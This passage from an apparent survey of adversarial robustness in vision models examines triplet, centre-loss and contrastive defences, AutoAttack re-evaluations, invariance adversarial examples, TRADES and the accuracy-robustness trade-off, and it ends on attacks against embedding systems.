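which always lies between −1 and 1. With $k=10$, dark pixels of 0.2 and 0.49 have embeddings of about −1 and −0.1, so the class is spread out and comes close to the bright class. With $k=1000$, both embeddings are almost exactly −1, and bright pixels from 0.51 upwards are almost exactly at 1. The classes are now about as compact and as far apart as they can be. But the boundary is still at 0.5, and changing a pixel of 0.49 by just over 0.01 still causes an error. A triplet or centre loss on clean images would reward the steeper function, although it is no more robust.

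Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019), in *MadNet*, recognised this problem and argued that a wide margin means nothing unless the network is also insensitive to its input. Let $\eta$ be the smallest distance between the embeddings of two images from different classes, and let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the embedding with respect to each pixel. They derived an approximate lower bound on the length of a successful change $\delta$:

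$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{\eta}{\|J(x)\|}.$$

Multiplying every embedding by ten scales the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the bound stays the same, as it should. The bound is still only an approximation, because it assumes that the slope at the image holds all the way to the boundary and that the attacker must reach another class's embeddings, although crossing the boundary is enough. In the $\tanh$ example with $k=1000$, the slope at 0.49 is only about 0.000008, because the function rises steeply only near 0.5. The formula therefore gives a minimum change of about 240,000, when the true figure is 0.01. A flat slope at the image also gives a gradient attack little to follow, so the network would look robust to a weak test.

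### Triplets with an adversarial anchor

The method of Mao and colleagues, triplet loss adversarial training, deals with the weak premise more directly, because it measures distances from images that have already been attacked. The anchor is an adversarial example made with PGD. The positive is a clean image of the same class, chosen at random, so it is usually a different picture from the one under attack. The negative is a clean image of another class. With $\tilde u_a$, $u_p$ and $u_n$ for the three embeddings, the loss for one triplet is

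$$L(\tilde x_a,y)+\lambda_1\max\big(0,\;D(\tilde u_a,u_p)-D(\tilde u_a,u_n)+m\big)+\lambda_2\big(\|\tilde u_a\|_2+\|u_p\|_2+\|u_n\|_2\big),$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss on the adversarial image and $D$ is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine. On CIFAR-10 the margin $m$ was 0.03, $\lambda_1$ was 2 and $\lambda_2$ was 0.001. Since $D$ depends only on angles, the network can't lower the triplet term by shrinking its embeddings, as networks did with the pairing loss.

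Generating adversarial examples takes the most computation in training, so each triplet contains only one. The attack changes the image to raise the classification loss, without using the triplet term. Mao and colleagues chose the adversarial image as the anchor because it tends to lie near the boundary between the true and false classes, and because the triplet loss measures the distances from the anchor to both the positive and the negative example.

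The negative is the image closest to the anchor among the images of other classes in the batch, which usually contains 500 images for CIFAR-10. Most randomly chosen negatives already satisfy the margin and add nothing to the loss. FaceNet searches each batch for the same reason.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands PGD from all 20 random starting points.

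| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps, 1 start | PGD, 20 steps, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
| Triplets, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| Triplets, clean anchor and adversarial positive | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% |
| Triplets, adversarial anchor and nearest negative | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

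The full method gained almost 5 points over adversarial training and lost about 1 point of clean accuracy. With random negatives, most of the apparent gain disappeared when the attack used 20 starts. This fits the explanation that random negatives contribute almost nothing, but it doesn't explain why clean accuracy was 6 points lower than with adversarial training alone. Something else may have gone wrong in that run.

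Random negatives improved accuracy on some datasets. On MNIST, under PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts, accuracy was 93.87% with adversarial training, 96.73% with random negatives and 96.79% with the nearest negatives. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 19.25%, 19.81% and 20.47%.

Mao and colleagues also varied the number of images searched for a negative. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.71% with 250 images, 50.46% with 500, 51.22% with 1,000 and 50.20% with 2,000. These differences are small, though they interpret them as a peak at moderate difficulty. The main experiment also searched 500 images but gave 51.59%, more than a point above the result for 500 here. Searching more images clearly slowed training. Each step took 1.8 seconds with a random negative, 2.7 with a search through 500 images and 6.0 with 2,000.

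Accuracy also improved under some attacks that training had not used. Under PGD attacks that limited the total length of the change instead of the change per pixel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.1%, compared with 36.8% for adversarial training. These attacks used only ten steps.

### Did the embeddings move as intended?

Mao and colleagues divided the average distance from attacked images to clean images of their true class by the average distance between those clean images. A ratio of 1 means that attacked images of deer, for example, are on average no farther from clean images of deer than the clean images are from each other. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8, the ratio was 3.60 for an ordinary network, 2.31 with logit pairing, 1.34 with adversarial training and 1.19 with the triplet loss.

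The high ratio for logit pairing reflects the difference between pairing an image with its own copy and pulling it towards its class. The ratio is a poor guide to robustness. Attacked images lay much farther from their class with logit pairing than with adversarial training, yet the two networks were almost equally accurate under the strongest attack. On MNIST, triplets left attacked images slightly farther from their own class than adversarial training did (1.07 compared with 1.04), but the network was more robust. The distance from attacked images to the wrong class changed more, rising from 1.31 to 1.85 times that class's own spread.

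### Centres instead of triplets

Two defences from 2019 built on centre loss, and neither needs adversarial examples during training, although both can use them.

The prototype conformity loss, from Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, gives each class its own region of the embedding space. Rozenberg and colleagues describe these regions as convex polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, and say the loss depends on the distance between an embedding and a ball around the centre of its class.

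The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss replaces the softmax loss altogether. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) started from earlier work showing that robust training can need far more data than ordinary training. They reasoned that packing the embeddings of each class densely together would make better use of the available data. A softmax loss spreads the embeddings out instead, because an embedding already on the correct side of the decision boundary can keep lowering its loss by moving farther from it.

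Pang and colleagues' loss has the same formula as centre loss, but the class centres $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ never move. They computed the centres before training so that they lie as far apart as possible for a given length. For ten classes, the best arrangement puts every pair of centres about 96° apart. Because the centres are fixed and distinct, a network that gives every image the same embedding can't bring the loss to zero, so training needs no softmax term to prevent collapse. The system assigns a new image to the class with the nearest centre.

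Pang and colleagues also tested ordinary centre loss and found that it did not give reliable robustness. They blamed the moving centres, which force a compromise between pulling features towards their centres and separating the classes through the softmax loss. They reported that fixing the centres greatly improved robustness with little extra computation, even under attacks they adapted to the method.

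### How AutoAttack tests a defence

By 2020, researchers were proposing defences faster than anyone could examine them individually. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. An image counts as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

- **Auto-PGD on the classification loss.** This version of PGD starts with large steps. At set checkpoints it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stopped.
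- **Auto-PGD on a rescaled loss.** It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** It searches for the smallest change that causes an error.
- **Square Attack.** It tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

The rescaled loss matters most for centre-type defences. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ the three highest scores in order. In its basic form, the loss is

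$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

Suppose the correct class scores 0 and the next two score −200 and −210. The usual classification loss turns these scores into probabilities, and $e^{-200}$ is about $10^{-87}$, too small for the number format that most networks use. The computed gradient is exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The rescaled loss is −200/210, or about −0.95. Dividing every score by 100 leaves it unchanged, so its gradient remains usable however large the scores are.

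Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 networks without a random component, all but one had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the original paper reported, and the exception was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. In 13 cases the accuracy was more than 10 points lower.

### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed a separate attack for each of 13 defences. All 13 were much weaker than their papers had reported, including the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss of Pang and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues argued, contrary to Pang and colleagues, that the original tests of this loss included no analysis of adaptive attacks.

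They noticed that the network's highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the scores by a large constant, which had broken an earlier defence, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then stopped using the classification loss. Since the system picks the nearest centre, their new attack moved the embedding towards each wrong centre $\mu_i$ in turn by minimising $\|f(x)-\mu_i\|_2^2$, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

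The table lists results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels. Croce and Hein measured the values in the last column with AutoAttack, except where the table names Tramèr and colleagues.

| Method | Adversarial training? | Clean | Claimed or first measured | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | Yes | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | Yes | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
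| Triplets (Mao and colleagues) | Yes | 86.2% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | Yes | 80.9% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | No | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| The same, retested by Tramèr and colleagues | No | – | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Prototype conformity loss | Probably not | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |

Croce and Hein do not say which version of the prototype conformity loss they tested. The claimed 32.3% fits the version without adversarial training. At a smaller perturbation budget of about 5 pixel levels, Mustafa and colleagues had reported 39.3% without adversarial training and 58.5% with it.

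The losses that relied on geometry alone gave negligible protection, and the results of individual attacks show why the original tests missed this. Against the Max-Mahalanobis network without adversarial training, Auto-PGD on the classification loss left accuracy at 89.5%, almost as high as on clean images. The same attack on the rescaled loss reduced accuracy to zero, and even Square Attack reduced it to 35.8%. This is gradient masking caused by the training loss, which packed the embeddings tightly around distant centres and so produced the extreme scores that made the gradients vanish.

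The triplet method held up much better. It lost 2.6 points under AutoAttack, about as much as adversarial training alone, and stayed 3.4 points ahead of it on the same type of network, so the triplet term does seem to improve robustness. But TRADES, which pairs an image only with its own copy, was almost 6 points more robust than the triplet method, so pulling an image towards its whole class is evidently not necessary for a good result.

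Adding adversarial training to the Max-Mahalanobis loss raised its accuracy from zero to 43.5%, slightly below adversarial training alone, so nearly all of that protection probably comes from the adversarial training. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pang and colleagues used a much smaller network than Mądry and colleagues. Still, Pang and colleagues had reported 55.0%, and the 11.5-point drop is by far the largest among the methods in the table that trained on adversarial examples.

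Training on adversarial examples makes the loss depend on how far a small pixel change can move an image's embedding. A loss on clean images depends only on where those images are embedded, so it can make classes compact without limiting this movement.

### MadNet and a contrastive detector

MadNet tries to fix the weak premise without necessarily using adversarial examples. It trains a Siamese network on pairs of images. For two images with embeddings $u_1$ and $u_2$, the Siamese term is

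$$\big(s-\cos(u_1,u_2)\big)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the images share a class and 0 otherwise. Images of different classes should therefore end up at right angles. Further terms reduce the spread within each class and penalise the size of the Jacobian, the bottom half of the fraction in the bound.

Rozenberg and colleagues reported 55.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 60.2% with it, under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of about 5 levels. They counted only images the network had classified correctly before the attack, so the figures are somewhat higher than ordinary robust accuracy.

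The results with adversarial training are also suspicious, because accuracy was 54.8% under the basic iterative method but 60.2% under PGD. The two attacks differ mainly in that PGD starts from a random point, which shouldn't make it much weaker. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different defence, also tested with ten steps, and suspected that the attacks had not converged. More steps, a larger step size and one additional type of attack reduced that defence's accuracy from 48% to zero. Rozenberg and colleagues argued that MadNet doesn't mask gradients, since black-box attacks did less harm than white-box ones, but adversarial logit pairing had passed the same check. MadNet's figures are therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially for the version without adversarial training.

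These losses can also help detect attacks. *Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) adds small encoders, trained partly with the contrastive loss of 2006, to the early layers of an adversarially trained classifier. For each new image, the system finds the ten nearest training images in each encoder's embedding space. If too many of them belong to a class other than the one the classifier predicts, it flags the image as suspicious.

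On SVHN, at a budget of about 13 levels, the classifier alone kept 22.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. With the detector added, the system correctly classified or flagged 79.7% of attacked images. Zizzo and colleagues then designed an attack to fool both parts at once, and the figure dropped to 51.3%. The detector still helped, since the classifier alone scored 28.9% against the same attack. But more than a quarter of all the attacked images had counted as successes only because the first attack was not designed to fool the detector.

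### Supervised contrastive defences since 2024

Recent defences often replace the triplet with a supervised contrastive loss, a version of InfoNCE that uses labels. Every image of the same class in the batch is a positive. If $P$ is the set of positives for an image and $c_q$ is its cosine with another image $q$, the loss for that image is

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{c_p/\tau}}{\sum_{q}e^{c_q/\tau}} ,$$

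where $q$ runs over all the other images in the batch.

Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used a supervised contrastive loss without adversarial training and tested it on CIFAR-100 with one-step attacks only. With a budget of 0.01, which changes each pixel value by at most about 3 levels, accuracy under attack was 20.4% with the contrastive loss and 19.7% without it. Adding the loss to a network after ordinary training made it slightly less robust, with accuracy of 19.8% compared with 20.2% at the same budget, and 7.1% compared with 8.2% at 0.03. A third version, with explicit margins, gained 0.6 points at 0.02.

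On 10,000 test images, a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance. More importantly, one-step attacks are the weakest in common use. An accuracy of about 20% against one, at well under half the usual budget, gives no reason to think that the network would withstand PGD. Against PGD, it would probably perform like the networks without adversarial training in the table above.

MOREL is a more serious attempt because it builds on adversarial training. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning*, Hotegni and Peitz (2024) add two loss terms to an existing method such as TRADES. The first uses cosine similarity to match each image with its adversarial copy. The second is the supervised contrastive loss, which they apply to clean images after an extra module has mixed the embeddings within each class. They discard this module after training.

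MOREL's contrastive term has hardly any influence. Its weight relative to the pairing term is 0.00001, and removing both the term and its module lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 49.01% to 48.85%. The classes were not very compact either. Even on the training images, the average distance within a class was about 90% of the average distance between classes. MOREL is therefore mostly a pairing method, and its results provide little evidence about the effect of pulling images towards their class.

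The full method improved somewhat on its baselines. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, using the best checkpoint from training, its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than that of the three methods it builds on. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.6 and 2.6 points higher than two of them and 0.4 points lower than TRADES.

The main AutoAttack figure in the MOREL paper can't be right. The paper gives a MOREL network 69.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 50.18% under 20-step PGD and 45.27% under Square Attack. Square Attack is one of AutoAttack's four parts, so at the same budget accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under Square Attack alone. Another table lists what appears to be the same network at 45.27% under AutoAttack. That is exactly the Square Attack result, which is possible only if the other three attacks fooled the network on no additional images. When Croce and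 Hein tested the network of Mądry and colleagues, the other attacks lowered accuracy from 53.1% under Square Attack alone to 44.0%. MOREL's true accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore probably below 45%.

The RobustBench leaderboard lets readers compare such figures. In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested used adversarial training and additional unlabelled images, and kept 59.5% accuracy at a budget of 8. The leader in Bunzel's data keeps about 75%, so MOREL would be about 30 points behind even if its 45.27% were correct. Because factors other than the loss also affect that gap, it is fairer to compare MOREL with its own baselines, over which its gains were small.

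## When a network becomes too invariant

Pairing an image with an altered copy makes sense only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. If someone edits a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, the network should change its answer too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks that fail to do so. Let $g(x)$ be the class that a network predicts for an image $x$ that it classifies correctly, and $O(x)$ the label that people give it. An invariance adversarial example is an altered image $x^*$ with

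$$g(x^*)=g(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\epsilon .$$

People must recognise $x^*$ as belonging to a different class, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count. Such an example is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example, where the true label stays the same and the prediction changes.

### How a pairing loss can cause the error

Suppose each image is a single number, with all images of one class at 0 and all images of the other at 1. If the pairing loss covers every change within the budget, it is zero only when every point within reach of an image has the same output as that image. With a budget of 0.6, the point 0.5 is within reach of both classes, so

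$$f(0)=f(0.5)=f(1).$$

Both classes then have the same output, and no classifier can tell them apart. In practice the classification loss opposes this, and training ends in a compromise. If the two classes' outputs are a distance $s$ apart, the output at 0.5 must differ from at least one of them by $s/2$ or more, so the pairing loss can't reach zero.

With a budget of 0.4, the conflict disappears. Points within reach of the first class lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and those within reach of the second lie between 0.6 and 1.4. A network that outputs 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it has no pairing loss and makes no errors. In general, the two losses are compatible if any two images from different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart.

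This condition covers only the images in the data. Suppose people would place the boundary between the classes at 0.3. With a budget of 0.4, training can still bring both losses to zero, but the network will then misclassify the point 0.35. To prevent this, the budget must also be smaller than the distance from each image to the nearest image that people would label differently, whether or not the dataset contains it.

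### Different pictures with identical outputs

Networks can become too invariant even without a pairing loss. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of numbers and can recover the image exactly from them. A few of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier doesn't use the rest.

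The team combined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. This worked with almost any image. The network's ImageNet error rate was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18, and a gradient-based version of the attack gave similar results on a ResNet-152. The team showed that the content had changed by presenting the pictures, without counting human labels, and the attack set no limit on how much an image could change.

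Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to the usual classification loss, which trains a network to find enough information to predict the label but not to use everything relevant. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but its error rate was 73.8% on test images without the pixel, because it had learned to use the pixel and ignore the digit.

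Their remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to make this impossible. Information about the class then has to go into the scores. This reduced the invertible network's error rate on images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a similar test with misleading background textures, the error rate fell from 73.7% to 60.0%.

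### Human labels for altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether training against small perturbations makes this problem worse. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar training image of a different class, trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then made the test digit as much like that image as the perturbation limit allowed. Another version limited the number of changed pixels instead, and its successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

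Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labels for an image were the same new digit.

| Alteration | Share of images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A small number of pixels | 55% |
| Budget 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Budget 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a budget of 0.3, the standard for MNIST, a fifth to a quarter of the altered digits had therefore become different digits. On the automated examples that changed people's labels at this budget, an undefended network predicted the new label 33% of the time, while the network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against PGD at the same budget, never did. These percentages probably rest on only 21 images, but a broader experiment supports them. When the team trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained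 with larger budgets matched people's labels less often.

A mathematical guarantee didn't prevent the error. Another group had trained a network and proved that, for 87% of test images, no change within a budget of 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same even when the image has changed enough that the answer should change too.

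Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits. A network can do well on these images using features that have little to do with a digit's shape. Tramèr and colleagues found that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after large perturbations. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the networks closer to human judgement, but at large perturbation budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

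A distance that always places images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels would solve the problem in principle. But the team proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

### Does the usual CIFAR-10 budget change labels?

Even changes within the much smaller budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 can alter what people see. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label, because they showed no clear object or seemed to show a different one.

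In 39% of these 727 cases, the network gave the same "wrong" answer as most of the human raters. The benchmark counted these answers as failures, although the network had changed its prediction much as people did. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. If people correctly label every altered image that the network gets right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%.

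Three raters from the research team are too few for a precise estimate. The images also came from attacks on a very robust network, and such attacks tend to produce more noticeable changes. Still, the result suggests that a network with 100% robust accuracy on this test would be too invariant.

### An angular loss against both errors

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks With Deep Metric Learning*, Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2023) tried to reduce both errors with a triplet loss. Like Mao and colleagues, they compared embeddings by angle instead of Euclidean distance. The anchor is a clean image and the negative is an image of another class. One triplet term uses an ordinary adversarial example as the positive, and another uses an invariance example.

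The table shows their MNIST accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Clean | Ordinary adversarial examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With ordinary adversarial triplets | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| With both kinds of triplet | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

Ovalle and colleagues call these results preliminary. They used only one dataset and one-step attacks. The method as printed also has a basic problem, because treating an invariance example as a positive pulls it towards its *old* class. If a 3 has become a 5, this trains the network to keep classifying it as a 3. Ovalle and colleagues don't state whether the last column uses the old labels or the new ones. If it uses the old ones, the higher score means the network has become more invariant, which is the error they wanted to reduce.

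Even when embeddings are measured by angle, the attacks still limit the change to each pixel, and someone still has to decide which changes alter the label.

### TRADES as a pairing loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, one of the most successful pairing methods. They start by splitting the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can make the network misclassify, into two parts:

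$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of clean images that it classifies correctly but whose distance from the decision boundary is within the perturbation budget. If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 clean images, and an attacker can push another 30 across the boundary, the robust error is 10% + 30% = 40%.

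Neither part has a useful gradient, so training replaces each with a smooth loss. With $p(x)$ for the network's class probabilities, the version in common use minimises the average of

$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the clean image. The second is a pairing loss, which compares the outputs for an image and its altered copy without using the label. The copy is the worst case, meaning the permitted image whose output differs most from the original's. The PGD search for it starts from a slightly noisy copy because the gradient of the pairing loss is zero at the original image.

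Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% on the clean image, but 60% and 40% on the worst copy. The KL divergence is 0.23, so with $\beta=6$ the pairing term adds 1.36 to the loss, while the classification term adds 0.11.

Stability training perturbs its copy of the input at random, while adversarial logit pairing attacks the classification loss but penalises the distance between logits. TRADES uses the same quantity for the attack and the penalty. Zhang and colleagues also tested stability training against an adversarial attack, which the original work had not done. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with random noise had 94.64% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 8. TRADES reached 84.92% and 56.61% in the same tests.

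The weight $\beta$ controls the balance between the two aims. These are the results for a smaller CIFAR-10 network:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same increase in $\beta$ raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

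Zhang and colleagues use an artificial example to show that the two aims can conflict. Each image is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push every image into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that ignores its input and gives every image the same class has a robust error of 50%, which is the best possible. The example breaks the condition from the start of this section, since images of different classes lie right next to each other.

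### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues had earlier constructed a different example, in which many weak clues together predict the class almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse them all with a small change. A robust classifier has to ignore these clues and accept lower accuracy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that such a conflict exists for some distributions of data, which leaves open whether photographs have such a distribution.

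In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four standard datasets. The table gives each distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
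| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

Excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the distances between training images all exceed twice the budget. The distances between test images and training images of other classes do too.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. After a change smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier picks the same class. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on images comes from training methods and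 is not inherent.

The proof is sound, but the measurements cover only images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that closer pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain none. On MNIST, the measured distance of 0.737 is more than twice the budget of 0.3. Yet in the human study, people gave a new label to 21 of the 100 digits that the automated attack altered within that budget. A classifier can therefore be perfectly robust on the MNIST test set and still misclassify digits that people can easily read.

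A robust classifier may also exist even when no training method can find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of two-class tasks, each with a perfectly robust classifier. A simple learning method finds a perfectly accurate classifier for every task, but no learning method averages even 51% robust accuracy across the family. The theorem shows that separation between classes is not enough to make robustness learnable, though the tasks are artificial, so it doesn't show that photographs are equally hard.

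Experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that learning is the main difficulty. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, this raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller, and robust accuracy fell slightly with ordinary adversarial training. All these tests used only ten steps of PGD.

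Changes to the pairing loss can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. Waseda and colleagues used one-way pairing and separate normalisation to raise a small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.23% to 67.04%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.66% to 22.25%. So at least part of the usual loss of accuracy can be avoided.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the definition of robust error is itself at fault. The usual definition compares the network's output at an altered image $x'$ with the true class probabilities at the *original* image $x$. They propose using the true probabilities at $x'$ instead:

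$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

Suppose the true probability of a class is 20% at $x$ and 60% at $x'$. A network that outputs 60% at $x'$ is wrong under the usual definition but right under the new one. The new definition removes the conflict in principle, but nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs. Pang and colleagues therefore train with a substitute that still compares the output at $x'$ with the label of $x$, using squared error instead of KL divergence. Networks trained this way reached the top ranks of RobustBench at the time, but they can't learn from the substitute where the correct label changes.

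Later theoretical work still finds a trade-off in some settings. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Its classes are overlapping bell-shaped clouds, so the separation condition doesn't hold. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) summarises another explanation, proposed by Nakkiran, that robust classifiers may need to be more complex than accurate ones, so a network that is too simple loses accuracy.

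The trade-off also persists in practice. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that when one of the best methods switched to a larger budget partway through training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

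## Systems whose output is the embedding itself

In face verification, image search and filters for duplicate or unwanted pictures, the model outputs the embedding itself, and the system acts on its distance from other embeddings. A classifier uses the embedding only as an intermediate step in predicting a class. Attackers can therefore cause different kinds of errors in embedding systems than in classifiers, and adversarial training needs a different loss.

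### Distances and thresholds instead of classes

Attackers usually try to raise a classifier's loss on the correct class. An embedding network often has no correct class to attack, because the people it compares may not appear in its training data and pictures uploaded to a website may have no labels. Even for a labelled training image, the right position for its embedding depends on where the network puts other images, which changes during training.

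An error occurs when a distance crosses a threshold. Suppose a system accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are less than 1 apart. Anna's new photograph is 0.8 from her stored one, and Ben's is 1.2 from it. An attack has to move an embedding by at least 0.2 to make the system reject Anna or accept Ben. An attacker needs a false match to unlock Anna's phone, but a missed match to get a banned picture past a filter.

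How much an attack can change a distance also depends on how many of the images the attacker controls. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, distinguishes template matching from clustering. In template matching, the system compares a new image with stored embeddings that the attacker can't change. In clustering, it groups unlabelled images by their distances from one another, and the attacker may have altered both images in a comparison. If the perturbation budget allows any embedding to move by at most $r$, an attack can change a distance by up to $r$ in template matching and up to $2r$ in clustering.

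Training is similarly complicated because the triplet loss for one image depends on two others, so the trainer has to decide which of the three to attack.

### Attacking one member of a pair or triplet

Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, set out three ways to do this. Write $\ell(x_i,x_j)$ for the contrastive loss on a pair. In the most literal version, the attacker changes every training image at once to raise the total loss:

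$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\;\sum_{i,j}\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\;x_j+\delta_j).$$

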